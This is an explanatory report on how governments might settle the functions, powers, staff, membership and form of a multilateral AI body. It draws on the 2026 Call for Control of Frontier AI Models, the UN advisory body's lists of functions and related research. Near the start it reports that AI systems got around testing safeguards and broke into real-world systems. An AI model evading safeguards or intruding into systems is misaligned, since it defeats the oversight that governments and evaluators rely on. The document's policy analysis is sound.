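# How multilateral AI bodies decide their functions and staffing before choosing an institutional model

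## What states decide when they create an AI body

Multilateral AI bodies are the organisations, panels and networks through which several governments work together on artificial intelligence. They can test AI models, set technical standards, check that states and companies keep their commitments, and share accident reports. States that want a new body can first list the work it should do, then decide what staff, money and legal form that work needs. They can also start with an organisation they already know and adapt it to AI. Most often this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In September 2026 the leaders of about twenty countries asked for such a body but left open what kind it should be.

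### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) on 21 September 2026, on the margins of the UN General Assembly. The Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The signatories call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test their models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. (An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.) They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region can draw on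 expertise and trusted evaluation. They also call on UN member states to "build on existing international mechanisms" and explore a new institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Verification means checking that a state or company keeps a commitment, rather than trusting that it does. A capability threshold is a defined level of model ability that triggers an agreed action. The signatories define neither term and say nothing about the institution beyond the line just quoted. As Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the Call does not create an agency, set any thresholds or establish a testing regime; governments would have to negotiate all of that.

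Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, though some of the press reported 22 countries. The signatories were Støre, Stubb, Finnish prime minister Petteri Orpo, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, and leaders or foreign ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, and the Greek outlet Infocom noted that Britain, France, Italy and Poland didn't either.

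The list has grown since. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026) already counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* (2026), which would bring the total to around 30. The two largest AI powers were still absent when Støre and Stubb held an online follow-up meeting on 28 October. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reported that leaders from 31 countries took part and that experts from the interested states will now discuss possible international mechanisms. Taking part in the meeting is not the same as signing, so the figure of 31 is weak evidence of how many governments back a new institution.

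Stubb told Politico, in an interview relayed by Infocom, that he would personally prefer a new institution within the UN, modeled on the IAEA. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre made the same comparison in the Norwegian newspaper VG. They left this model out of the Call because Stubb did not want governments that distrust the UN to reject the idea for that reason alone. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, since he thinks both groups are more focused than the UN. The Call therefore leaves out the institution's form mostly for diplomatic reasons, not because Stubb and Støre concluded that its work should be decided first, although governments could still proceed that way.

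### Five decisions in one sentence

"Enable verification" doesn't specify what staff a body would need. Accounts published on the day of the launch already differ on what the work would involve. In the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish press release, Stubb speaks of international bodies that would set standards and monitor their verification. The Swiss site cash.ch described a single institution that sets binding benchmarks and carries out the checks itself. A small office could approve other people's methods of checking, but doing the checks takes inspectors, laboratories and a right of entry.

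Governments have to settle five matters before an AI body can operate: its functions, powers and access, staff and budget, membership, and legal form.

From here on, "function" means a recurring task with a defined output and a defined user. Testing a model and reporting the result to governments is a function, but "promoting safe AI" is not, because it has no defined output or user. The three tasks in the Call fall between these examples. Convening states when a capability threshold is reached, for instance, involves three separate jobs: defining the threshold, measuring models against it, and calling the meeting. The first two need technical specialists and a steady supply of models to test, while the third mainly needs political authority.

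States decide the body's powers and access, meaning what it may demand to do its work. They decide whether its staff can test a model before release or only afterwards, whether staff may see the company's own test results, and whether a government can refuse them. Lawyers write these decisions into the mandate, the set of tasks and powers that the founding document gives the body. If a mandate lists a function but withholds the access it needs, the staff end up summarising what companies choose to publish.

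The staff and budget decision concerns the secretariat, the permanent staff who carry out a body's work under the direction of its member states. Negotiators find this decision easy to postpone. In November 2026 France, which had stayed out of the September launch, gathered five other governments and a group of AI companies behind a "Paris call for AI safety and security"; BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere among the companies. Under that text, non-sensitive results from model evaluations would go into a public directory, but the French presidency's communiqué had no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). It is easy to overlook that a directory needs staff to chase late submissions, decide what counts as sensitive, and notice when two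 companies have measured different things under the same name.

Membership covers who joins, who votes and which official speaks for each country. It also limits what the body can do. Most of the companies that build frontier models are in the United States and China, so a body made up only of the Call's signatories could write standards and hold meetings, but it could not require most of those companies to give it access to their laboratories. It would need consent from the companies or from the US and Chinese governments, which would not be members.

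The last of the five decisions is the institutional model, which is the body's legal and organisational form, such as a treaty agency, an expert panel, a network of national institutes or a club of states. Founders often take the model from an existing organisation. People outside government find this decision the easiest to picture, which is probably why public debate tends to begin there.

Negotiators who start by choosing an institutional model also take on its functions, staffing and rules. In 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, favoured an AI organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured one like the IAEA. Nabil (2023), in *Global AI Governance and the UN*, observed that the two organisations would differ fundamentally in function and design, even though both men seemed to be asking for a global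 AI agency. If governments had simply agreed to copy CERN, the new body would do research in a shared laboratory. Its staff would be scientists and engineers, and much of its money would go on equipment, which for AI means computing power. Its members would be the states willing to pay, with contributions scaled to national income. It would have no power to enter anyone else's premises, because a laboratory doesn't need it. CERN's founding convention of 1953 also requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. That requirement suits particle physics, but it would prevent an AI body from confidentially warning governments that a new model can help someone make a pathogen.

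In this case, the negotiators lost verification when they chose CERN's institutional form, although none of them had argued against it. They could amend the CERN model to add a right of access or a secrecy clause, but each amendment would remove some of what made CERN attractive as a starting point.

### Ramos's argument for beginning with the work

Gabriela Ramos, formerly chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and its negotiator at the G20, argued in IPS Journal in October 2026 that governments should first decide what an international AI body needs to do, then supply the expertise and budget to do it. This is functions-first design, in which governments decide a body's tasks and staffing before its form. The alternative is model-first design, in which they choose an existing organisation as the pattern and fit the tasks to it.

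Ramos started with the UN Security Council's meeting on AI the month before. The Council's mandate is peace and security, which she thinks kept the discussion away from jobs, inequality and discrimination. Many members also warned the Council not to intrude on the work of other UN agencies. She sees this as the result of taking a new problem to whichever organisation is available, which leaves each organisation covering part of the problem and none in charge.

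She argues that in past crises governments started with the problem and what a new body had to do about it, rather than waiting for the perfect institutional fit. They founded the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. More recently, they used the OECD's Inclusive Framework on Base Erosion and Profit Shifting to tackle corporate tax avoidance.

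The examples support her on speed, but all three bodies grew up within or alongside the OECD, which could offer premises, staff rules and experienced officials from the first day. Their founders could concentrate on functions partly because the OECD already provided much of the institutional form they needed. The tax framework is also a mixed precedent by her own account. It produced the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, but the effort unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States. A clear function did not protect the agreement from the loss of its most important member, and an AI body would face the same risk.

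Ramos is more specific about functions than the Call's signatories. She would add mandatory risk registries and an emergency mechanism, and she wants evaluations to cover effects on people as well as technical dangers. She also insists on an independent technical body, and cites the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention as an example. It prepares assessments of each country, which the members approve by "consensus minus one", so a single government cannot block a finding. That rule concerns the body's powers and has little to do with its legal form, which suggests that founders can borrow a good rule from an existing organisation without copying the rest of it.

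She raises the problem of membership but doesn't solve it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision works, she argues, because its members are officials with roughly the same responsibilities at home. AI has no comparable group of officials, since few countries have an AI ministry and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. Even if states agreed on exactly what an AI body should do, they would still have to decide which officials should sit on it.

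### The case for starting from a known model

Using an existing organisation as a model gives negotiators something concrete to discuss. A foreign minister who has never read a model evaluation still understands roughly that "an IAEA for AI" would involve inspectors, a governing board and reports to member states. Without such a model, governments can agree on a phrase like "an institution able to enable verification" and discover a year later that they meant different things by it. The different versions of the Call on the day of its launch suggest that this had already begun. An existing organisation's statute also has tested provisions on voting, budget shares, staff immunities and withdrawal, which government lawyers know from decades of practice. Drafting new ones takes time, and every new clause gives a reluctant state another chance to object.

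This is a serious argument, but it is stronger on legal clauses than on shared pictures. Clauses on immunities or budget shares depend little on whether the staff inspect enrichment plants or test language models, so drafters can easily copy them late in the process. A shared picture is harder to control, because people who agree on "an IAEA" have also partly agreed to inspection, near-universal membership and a place in the UN system. Stubb's caution shows that the place in the UN system may be enough to lose some governments.

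Others doubt that governments should be designing a new body at all. Carme Artigas, then co-chair of the UN's advisory body on AI, did not want an international agency for the technology (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency for AI*). Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Call itself. In the cash.ch report, he says that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on undisturbed, and that the European Union and the United States could already hold developers to account under existing law. His objection about delay applies to both design routes, since each takes time, but less to a single function that can start small. At the October meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, supported incident reporting and suggested that interested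 countries begin with a pilot before trying anything wider. A pilot would need some agreed forms and a secure channel, but no treaty.

### The bodies that exist in December 2026

The signatories of the Call want UN members to build on existing mechanisms, so a designer needs to know what those are. Published lists are broad. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, includes a regional declaration on AI in the media, a series of summits on military AI and a development hub. Declarations and summits may matter a good deal, but they don't involve staff regularly producing work for users. The table includes only bodies and standing arrangements with continuing work of their own.

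| Body | Main task | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Yearly scientific report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects | UN expert panel: 40 members serving in a personal capacity for three years |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yearly discussion among governments and other participants | UN meeting open to all member states |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Sharing information on models, risks and incidents; making technical work compatible | Network of national bodies, without a treaty |
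| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | Policy principles, analysis and tracking of incidents | Programme and partnership inside an existing treaty organisation |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Technical standards, including some for AI | UN specialised agency |
| UNESCO | Helping states assess their readiness to apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics | UN specialised agency |
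| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on AI development and governance | New intergovernmental organisation, on China's initiative |

The details of the scientific panel come from AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*. Those of the network of public institutes that test advanced models come from the UK government's announcement at the May 2024 Seoul summit.

Existing bodies cover the Call's three tasks unevenly. Several already set standards, and governments compete for influence in them. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* describes a state-backed Chinese academy leading the work on evaluation at the ITU, and argues that China has understood better than others how much standards bodies decide when treaties are out of reach. The UN's dialogue convenes states on a schedule rather than when a model crosses a threshold. None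 of the seven has the standing task of verifying that developers of frontier models keep their promises.

Participation is also uneven. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) reported that 118 countries were outside every significant international AI governance initiative, and AEI quotes the companion figure that only seven countries, all developed, belonged to every one. The new UN panel and dialogue are meant to narrow that gap by giving many more governments a place in the discussion, but neither gives them a way to check a model.

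## Drawing up the list of functions

A government that wants a way to check AI models has to say what it wants checked and who needs the results. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for international AI bodies and found that most were vague about the specific attributes the new institution would need. Designers can avoid much of this vagueness by describing every function in the same four parts: the harm (or missed benefit), the action that would change it, the output, and the user.

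### From a harm to a task

An international body rarely prevents a harm directly. Its staff test or write something, and then a ministry, a company or a hospital acts differently. The designer has to name that change first, because it determines what the staff should produce and for whom.

The action is also the easiest part to skip. The UN AI Advisory Body, made up of 39 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2023. The experts begin by arguing that power is concentrated, with a few companies in even fewer states controlling AI's development and collecting most of the rewards while the harms fall unevenly. Their remedies include making national rules interoperable and harmonising standards. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), the law professor Kaye asked why interoperability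 would be the solution if concentration is the problem. He accepted that harmonised rules give multinational companies predictability, but he could not see what a regulator with its own approach to data protection would gain. He was also puzzled that the experts never raised competition law.

The experts mention that common protocols for testing and data exchange could help start-ups, especially in the Global South, deploy products across borders. If this worked, it would reduce concentration a little. But it is a much narrower task than harmonising regulation, its users are start-ups rather than regulators, and readers couldn't infer it from the heading alone.

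The method works the same way for missed benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives three reasons why commercial AI may not reach the people who would gain most from it. A model may not handle their language or suit local conditions, it may cost too much, or the developer may refuse the deep access that people need to build useful applications with it. "Spreading the benefits of AI" covers all three problems, but the tasks needed to solve them have little in common. Staff would close a language gap by collecting text and speech and adapting a model. They would lower the price by negotiating bulk contracts, as Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, does with drug companies. Getting deeper access would require lawyers and probably a secure computing facility.

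### Worked example: a model that can help with cyberattacks

Suppose a designer starts from the sentence "a model can help with cyberattacks". The UN AI Advisory Body similarly warns that AI-enabled cyber tools increase the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. Ho and colleagues are a little more specific, and mention models that write code, scan software for weaknesses and produce malware that keeps changing its form. These statements describe what a model can do, rather than the harm that people suffer as a result. For example, an attacker might use a new model to find a flaw in a water company's control software and shut off the supply before the company has fixed it.

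The developer could change that outcome by holding the model back, the police by catching the attacker sooner, or the water company by fixing the flaw first. If the designer wants the developer to hold the model back, the output is a verdict on whether the model meets a standard, and its user is a regulator with the power to delay a release. If the designer wants the water company to fix the flaw, the output is a warning that reaches the company in time. Staff might run the same tests in both cases, but the legal powers would be very different. A body that only issues warnings needs access to the model but no say over its release.

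Say the states choose the warning. An international body won't know who runs the water supply in each country, but the national cyber-security agency should, so the agency is the user. To act, it needs to know which kinds of software the model can attack, how much human help the model needs, and when the developer plans to release it. It doesn't need working attack code, and staff would be wise to leave that out in case the report leaks. The designer can now write two functions:

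- Before a developer releases a frontier model, test whether it can find and exploit flaws in an agreed set of infrastructure software, and send the result in a standard form to the cyber-security agency of each member state at least 14 days before release.
- If a model passes an agreed level in that test, notify the same agencies and the developer within 24 hours, naming the types of software at risk.

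The 14 days and 24 hours are placeholders for negotiators to debate. The "agreed level" is a capability threshold that someone has to define first. Notification is a separate task because it happens rarely and mainly requires a duty officer and a secure channel. Negotiators could borrow from existing warning procedures. Maas and Villalobos point to two that AI proposals had overlooked: the World Health Organization's declaration of a public health emergency of international concern, and the IAEA's 1986 convention on early notification of a nuclear accident.

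Writing the task out in this detail reveals problems that are hard to see in the original sentence. Some member states run offensive cyber units, which would learn which model to try if every member received the notice. The states might therefore have to restrict who receives the details, or delay them until a fix exists. A country whose agency can't act on a warning gets nothing from the function unless somebody also helps it build that capacity, which is a separate task with its own costs. Access is less of a problem. According to Ho and colleagues, model evaluations can be developed through an API (the online interface through which outsiders send requests to a model), whereas research into a model's inner workings requires its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Companies would therefore need to provide only the less sensitive kind of access for the test above, although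 they would have to provide it before release.

A useful check on any function is to ask what the user will do differently when the output arrives. The UN AI Advisory Body lists a task called "risk classification", in which staff would rate existing and upcoming models on a scale from "untenable" to "low to no risks". The Advisory Body doesn't say who would use the rating, which covers every risk at once. A cyber-security agency that received the rating "high-level" would not know whether to call the water company or prepare for faked election videos.

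### What the main lists contain

The UN experts set out seven functions, which they thought any international regime for AI should perform "at least":

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what that implies.
2. Make governance efforts around the world interoperable and ground them in international norms.
3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk management frameworks.
4. Facilitate the development and use of AI for economic and social benefit.
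5. Promote collaboration on talent, computing power, datasets and AI for the UN's development goals.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response.
7. Ensure compliance and accountability based on norms.

They divided these into 15 subfunctions and estimated how long each would take to set up, from 6 to 12 months for horizon scanning to more than 36 months for verification. They described their approach as "form follows function" and left the choice of form to a later phase. They reviewed eleven existing institutions, including the IAEA and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and concluded that AI has too many uses and stakeholders for an exact copy of any of them to fit. Although their declared method put functions first, most of the descriptions still cite existing organisations as inspiration, such as the IPCC for assessment, CERN for pooled research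 and the World Trade Organization for settling disputes.

Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed eight functions. Four concern research and the spread of technology: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and models. The researchers then marked each function "yes", "maybe" or "no" against four goals: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development, and managing geopolitical risk.

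This grid helps designers see which functions to leave out. States that only want to harmonise regulation need just two of the eight functions, setting standards and helping to implement them. Monitoring compliance gets a "no" for that goal and a "yes" only for managing geopolitical risk, where states have reasons to undercut each other. It gets a "maybe" for safe development, so even a safety body may not need to carry out inspections.

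Ho and colleagues then grouped the functions into four possible institutions: a commission of experts, a governance organisation that sets standards and might monitor compliance with them, a partnership that develops and distributes AI, and a joint safety research project. They don't claim that the list is complete or that their grouping is the best one.

Maas and Villalobos sorted proposals into seven types of institution: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits or access. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists only four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards and harmonising regulation, sharing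 benefits, and promoting collective security. It predicts several overlapping institutions in each area rather than one body for everything, an arrangement political scientists call a regime complex.

| Function | UN AI Advisory Body | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Yes, as risk classification | Within compliance monitoring and safety research | Only within some enforcement proposals | Only as guidelines for testing |
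| Standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verification | Yes | Yes, as compliance monitoring | Yes, under enforcement | Within standards |
| Information sharing | Yes | Through expert consensus | Through expert consensus and early warning | Yes, with a clearing-house |
| Emergency response | Yes | No | Yes | Within collective security |
| Joint research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, pending a review of gaps |
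| Distribution of benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agreement among the four lists is strongest on standards and on sharing benefits. Surprisingly, none of them gives testing its own heading, and only the UN experts make it a separate line of work, even though it was one of the main demands in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Timing probably explains much of this, because the lists date from 2023 and early 2024, when governments were only beginning to found AI safety institutes, which the UN experts still called "emerging". A designer working in 2026 shouldn't read the lists as a judgement that testing doesn't matter.

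### Why the lists disagree

One list has four functions and another has fifteen mostly because they describe different kinds of thing, not because they reflect disagreement about what AI governance involves. Ho and colleagues list tasks, while the Carnegie paper lists goals such as "collective security", which states want and which could take dozens of tasks to achieve. The Carnegie paper's four functions look more like the four goals in Ho's grid than like Ho's eight functions.

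Maas and Villalobos define a function as the purpose or role of an institutional model, so their categories describe organisations. These categories suit a literature review but are harder to use for design, because a real organisation can fit more than one. Their review treats the IAEA as an example of policy coordination and as the leading example of enforcement. It also lists the agency's nuclear fuel bank under distribution of benefits and its convention on accident notification under emergency response. The IAEA therefore appears in four of the seven models. Someone who asks for "an IAEA for AI" could mean any of the four, and each would need different staff.

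The same confusion can arise within a single category. Maas and Villalobos group bans, export-control lists, licensing, inspections and registers of key materials under enforcement. A licensing office decides applications one at a time, while a register needs data entry and audits. Founders who write "enforcement" into a mandate have chosen a type of organisation but not yet its tasks.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. Ho and colleagues consider whether an international body should control the inputs to AI, such as computing power, because restricting them could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and make monitoring easier. They acknowledge that this has large drawbacks, since the technology has so many harmless uses. The UN list of functions does not include control of inputs, and the UN experts want to widen access to computing power, especially for poorer countries. The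 two groups start from different harms, so more careful wording won't settle this disagreement.

They also differ over what expert assessment should produce. Ho and colleagues want scientific consensus because a shared view of the risks would make joint action easier. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) would rather have staff collect evidence widely and publish it, including disagreements. Their draft study *AI Global Governance*, written for the civil society groups Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law (ECNL), argues that when governments must adopt an assessment by consensus, as at the IPCC, states can press for the removal of awkward findings. For AI, their approach seems safer, since experts disagree about so much that a text everyone accepts might contain very little. But a minister looking for political cover would get more from a consensus statement,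 so the choice of output depends heavily on the user.

### Functions that help each other and functions that clash

Some tasks are better done by the same body. Setting standards and helping regulators implement them belong together, since the staff who assist a regulator soon find out which parts of a standard nobody can apply. Ho and colleagues see an "obvious pairing" between a commission that summarises research and a project that conducts it. Maas and Villalobos suggest several hybrids for further study, including an integrated regulator that would both coordinate policy and verify compliance.

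Two functions clash when doing one well gives staff a reason to do the other badly. The best-known case is a body that both promotes a technology and polices it. Canales and colleagues criticise the IAEA for encouraging nuclear energy while also policing it. They link this contradiction to the agency's slow response to the Fukushima disaster and to criticism of its reporting on safety standards, and they advise against using it as a model for monitoring AI risks. But they also call it a good model for sharing technology, because countries must meet its standards before they can benefit from its knowledge and training. Combining the two functions therefore gives states a reason to accept oversight, even though it weakens that oversight.

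Designers of AI bodies face the same choice in a sharper form. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced models could reward states for joining a governance regime. But the body would then hold powerful general-purpose systems and face pressure to share them, and a system strong enough to defend against dangerous AI could do great damage if somebody copied it. Ho and colleagues propose tight security, a clear mandate, and either excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends or making membership of the regime a condition of access. It seems possible to keep the incentive while having one body test and certify states and a separate one share technology only with those certified. The testers' budget and reputation would then not depend on how much technology is shared.

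Incident reporting conflicts with punishment in a similar way. The UN list groups information sharing and liability schemes in one subfunction called "enforcement". A company that expects its accident report to be used as evidence in a liability claim will disclose less. If governments want both candid reports and penalties, they need at least a rule about who may see the reports and for what purpose.

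Different functions can also require different memberships. Broad membership helps to build long-term agreement, but Ho and colleagues think that smaller groups of frontier AI states may have to deal with urgent risks first. The Carnegie Endowment paper proposes giving each function its own forum and membership. It acknowledges that this creates gaps and duplication between forums, and allows a dissatisfied state to turn to whichever forum suits it.

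### Signs of a bad list

A poorly defined function is easiest to spot when its verb has no output. "Facilitate", "promote" and "reinforce" all appear in the UN headings, and a secretariat could work on any of them for ten years without anyone being able to tell whether it had finished. Some of the 15 subfunctions are better. One is to "prepare a public review" of AI policies at least every six months, which sets a product and a deadline. But it is labelled "scientific assessment", and reviewing policies isn't science. A director who hired from the label would look for machine-learning researchers, when the description calls for lawyers and policy analysts. Another subfunction, "inclusive participation", is a rule about how to run a body and has no product of its own.

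A list can also grow to include everyone's wishes. The UN experts' functions include data labelling, environmental indicators, dispute resolution and "off-switches", and there is a sensible case for each. The group had 39 members and published two months after its creation, so adding an item was probably much easier than persuading a colleague to drop one. In a long list, small urgent tasks get lost inside big slow ones. Incident reporting is in the title of the sixth UN function but has no subfunction of its own. The experts place that function's work in two subfunctions, one on enforcement and one on stabilisation and response, and expect both to take more than 36 months. A pilot like the one Lawrence Wong suggested could start much sooner.

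The third sign is the lack of any ranking by priority. Kaye complained that the UN experts set out their functions without indicating which would be advisable now, and called the result aspirational. The experts did arrange the functions by "institutional hardness", an undefined term, and estimated set-up times. Neither helps a finance ministry decide what to fund first, since a function can be quick to set up and still not be worth much.

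Canales and colleagues tried to supply a ranking. They found that the seven functions overlapped. Harmonising standards, for example, repeats parts of both the interoperability function and the assessment function, and they saw the two functions on access to AI as two sides of the same coin. They merged the seven into four and put them in order:

1. horizon scanning, scientific consensus and risk monitoring
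2. coordination of legal and technical standards, grounded in human rights
3. cooperation on access to knowledge, data and infrastructure
4. accountability, including rapid response and remedies for people harmed

They placed the first two at the top because existing efforts are fragmented and because the UN is good at exchanging information and coordinating. They insist that the other functions may be just as urgent but need more agreement before anyone can set them up. The ranking is therefore based partly on feasibility, which is reasonable for scheduling work but risky for judging its importance. In the cyber example, it would put testing near the front and rapid response at the back, so water companies would have to wait for the function that reaches them. A designer can avoid this by ranking precise tasks, such as the 24-hour notice, instead of whole categories.

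### The human rights objection

Canales and colleagues also object, more fundamentally, that the UN experts named existing institutions as inspiration without analysing how well those institutions work or how they affect people's rights. They argue that the UN should carry out a human rights impact assessment (a study of whose rights a planned body could affect, and how) and publish the findings before it founds any new AI body.

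They tried a lighter version on 17 existing or proposed mechanisms, using mostly public sources and a few interviews, and say it was not a full assessment. They looked at which rights each mechanism affects, what it publishes, who can take part, and whether people can appeal. They concluded, for example, that the Financial Action Task Force and the payments network SWIFT have hurt developing countries and vulnerable groups by focusing too much on punishment. Gavi has a permanent board seat for civil society groups, but the people who receive the vaccines have no direct say in how it is run.

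In their interim report, the UN experts had already made international law, including human rights law, one of five guiding principles, and said that any scheme to protect global stability from AI risks must rest on human rights. Kaye welcomed the principle but thought it needed much more detail, and noted that the experts never mentioned the UN's own human rights office. Designers can use such a principle to identify which norms apply, but they still need to work out whether a particular task would break them.

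However, assessing a bare list of functions would probably miss most of what Canales and colleagues found. The damage in their examples comes largely from sanctions, voting rules and closed doors, which states settle when they decide on powers and membership, so the full assessment makes more sense once there is a draft mandate. At the listing stage, a designer can add one question to the four parts of each function: who could this output hurt? For example, a government that spies on journalists would learn from the cyber warning which new model is good at breaking into which software. Negotiators would want to know about that risk before agreeing to send the notice to every member state.

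## Deciding which functions need an international body

A well-defined function doesn't necessarily need an international body. A national institute could test whether a new model can attack infrastructure software and simply email the result to agencies abroad. A designer can sort the list by asking three questions about each function:

1. Does national action fall short because the effects cross borders?
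2. Does an existing body already do the work?
3. Will the states that host the leading developers grant the access it needs?

Designers can use three tests to decide which functions need an international body: the cross-border test, the existing-body test and the access test. The access test should come last, because governments can change their minds within a year or two while the harm remains. A designer who starts with access will drop functions that are impossible this year and may forget that they were needed.

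### Effects that cross borders and bodies that exist

If crossing a border were enough to justify an international body, every AI function would qualify, because almost everything about AI crosses one somewhere. In its final report of September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body noted that even AI's raw materials, from minerals to training data, come from all over the world, and it called the case for global governance "irrefutable". A stricter test is whether a rich and competent government, acting alone, would still fail. If it would, the function needs other states. If it wouldn't, the countries that struggle lack capacity, and a donor can help them without founding a new body. For example, Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports UN figures from November 2026 that give high-income countries about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents and low-income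 countries six. That gap is alarming, but a single donor government could narrow it by paying for another team.

Testing only partly passes the stricter test. One good test of a model can serve every country, apart from questions about local languages and conditions, and a national institute can run it. But a single institute can't produce results that foreigners trust and can compare with others. If the British and Japanese institutes each test a model using different tasks, an agency in Kenya can't tell which model is more dangerous. The international work is therefore to agree on methods and deliver results. Existing bodies already do some of this. The UN experts counted new AI institutes or offices in Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union, and the network of safety institutes links many of them.

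Setting AI standards clearly needs international work, since companies sell the same model in many countries, but many bodies already do it. The UN experts counted the AI standards from four large standards bodies, the ITU, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the ISO and the IEC, and found that the total rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by the middle of 2024. Yet those bodies had no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". Another standards body would probably produce more standards, when the existing ones still need to be compared.

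The case for an international body is strongest for verification. A government can inspect the companies on its own territory, but it can't check whether a rival government is doing the same, except by spying. No existing AI body carries out such checks on frontier developers.

Information sharing also needs an international body, because a warning is most useful in countries that the attackers haven't reached yet. The OECD already tracks incidents, and the UN experts wanted states to use a twice-yearly dialogue to voluntarily describe incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. These are reasonable ways to learn lessons, but they are too slow to help a water company that has 24 hours to fix its software.

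### Use, select, change, create

Governments have alternatives to founding a new body, even if no existing one quite does the job. *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), by the political scientists Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal, describes four options that governments tend to try in order. They first use the institution that normally handles the subject. If it proves unsatisfactory, or if several institutions could plausibly do the work, they choose among the existing ones. If none is good enough, they change one, for instance by widening its mandate. They create a new body only when the other options have failed.

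Officials have limited time and can't foresee how an institution will behave, so they stop at the first option that seems good enough. Each step from using an existing body towards creating a new one also tends to cost more than the last, with less predictable results. A government that uses the ITU already knows the voting rules, the budget and most of the people, while one that creates a body has to negotiate its functions, powers, staff, membership and legal form, and then find the money. This is a bad time to ask the UN for that money, because the General Assembly's 2026 budget of $3.45 billion largely followed a proposal to cut funds by 15 per cent and staff by nearly 19 per cent, according to the United Nations.

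Jupille, Mattli and Snidal describe what governments do without showing that governments are right to do it. "Good enough" can mean a poor fit that nobody has the energy to fix, which is roughly Ramos's complaint about taking AI to the Security Council. Creating a new body can also be easier than changing an existing one. Giving the ITU power to test unreleased models would require persuading nearly every government in the world, whereas six governments could start a small testing club with a memorandum. Still, the sequence is a good default because it requires advocates of a new body to explain why the usually easier steps would not be enough.

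### The UN's inventory of its own work

UN agencies have argued for using existing institutions. More than 40 UN entities, led by the ITU and UNESCO, worked on the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), an inventory of what the UN system already does on AI. They grouped the work into scientific assessment, consensus-building and norms, regulatory coordination with monitoring and enforcement, support for development, and coordination within the UN. They concluded that no single arrangement suits all of these, that UN entities had already tested the critical functions, and that new efforts should build on current ones.

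Drawing on the same inventory, the UN AI Advisory Body listed 27 UN-related instruments, such as human rights treaties and trade agreements, that may apply to AI in particular fields. Of these, 23 are binding. It also listed 29 documents written specifically about AI, none of them binding.

A designer should read the inventory carefully, since the agencies were assessing their own usefulness and much of their experience comes from other subjects. The UN's knowledge of audits and monitoring comes from bodies for civil aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, and the agencies warn that AI is far more decentralised. They also recommend that the UN invest in its own detailed AI expertise, which suggests that it didn't have enough. Decades of inspecting reactors teach an agency how to run an inspectorate, but not how to test a language model. The existing-body test should therefore require a current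 output on AI and the name of someone who uses it.

### The advisory body's final report

After publishing the interim list of seven functions, the UN experts consulted more than 500 specialists in 18 "deep dives" and received over 250 written submissions. In the final report, they applied their own version of the existing-body test to the arrangements already in place and found three kinds of gap.

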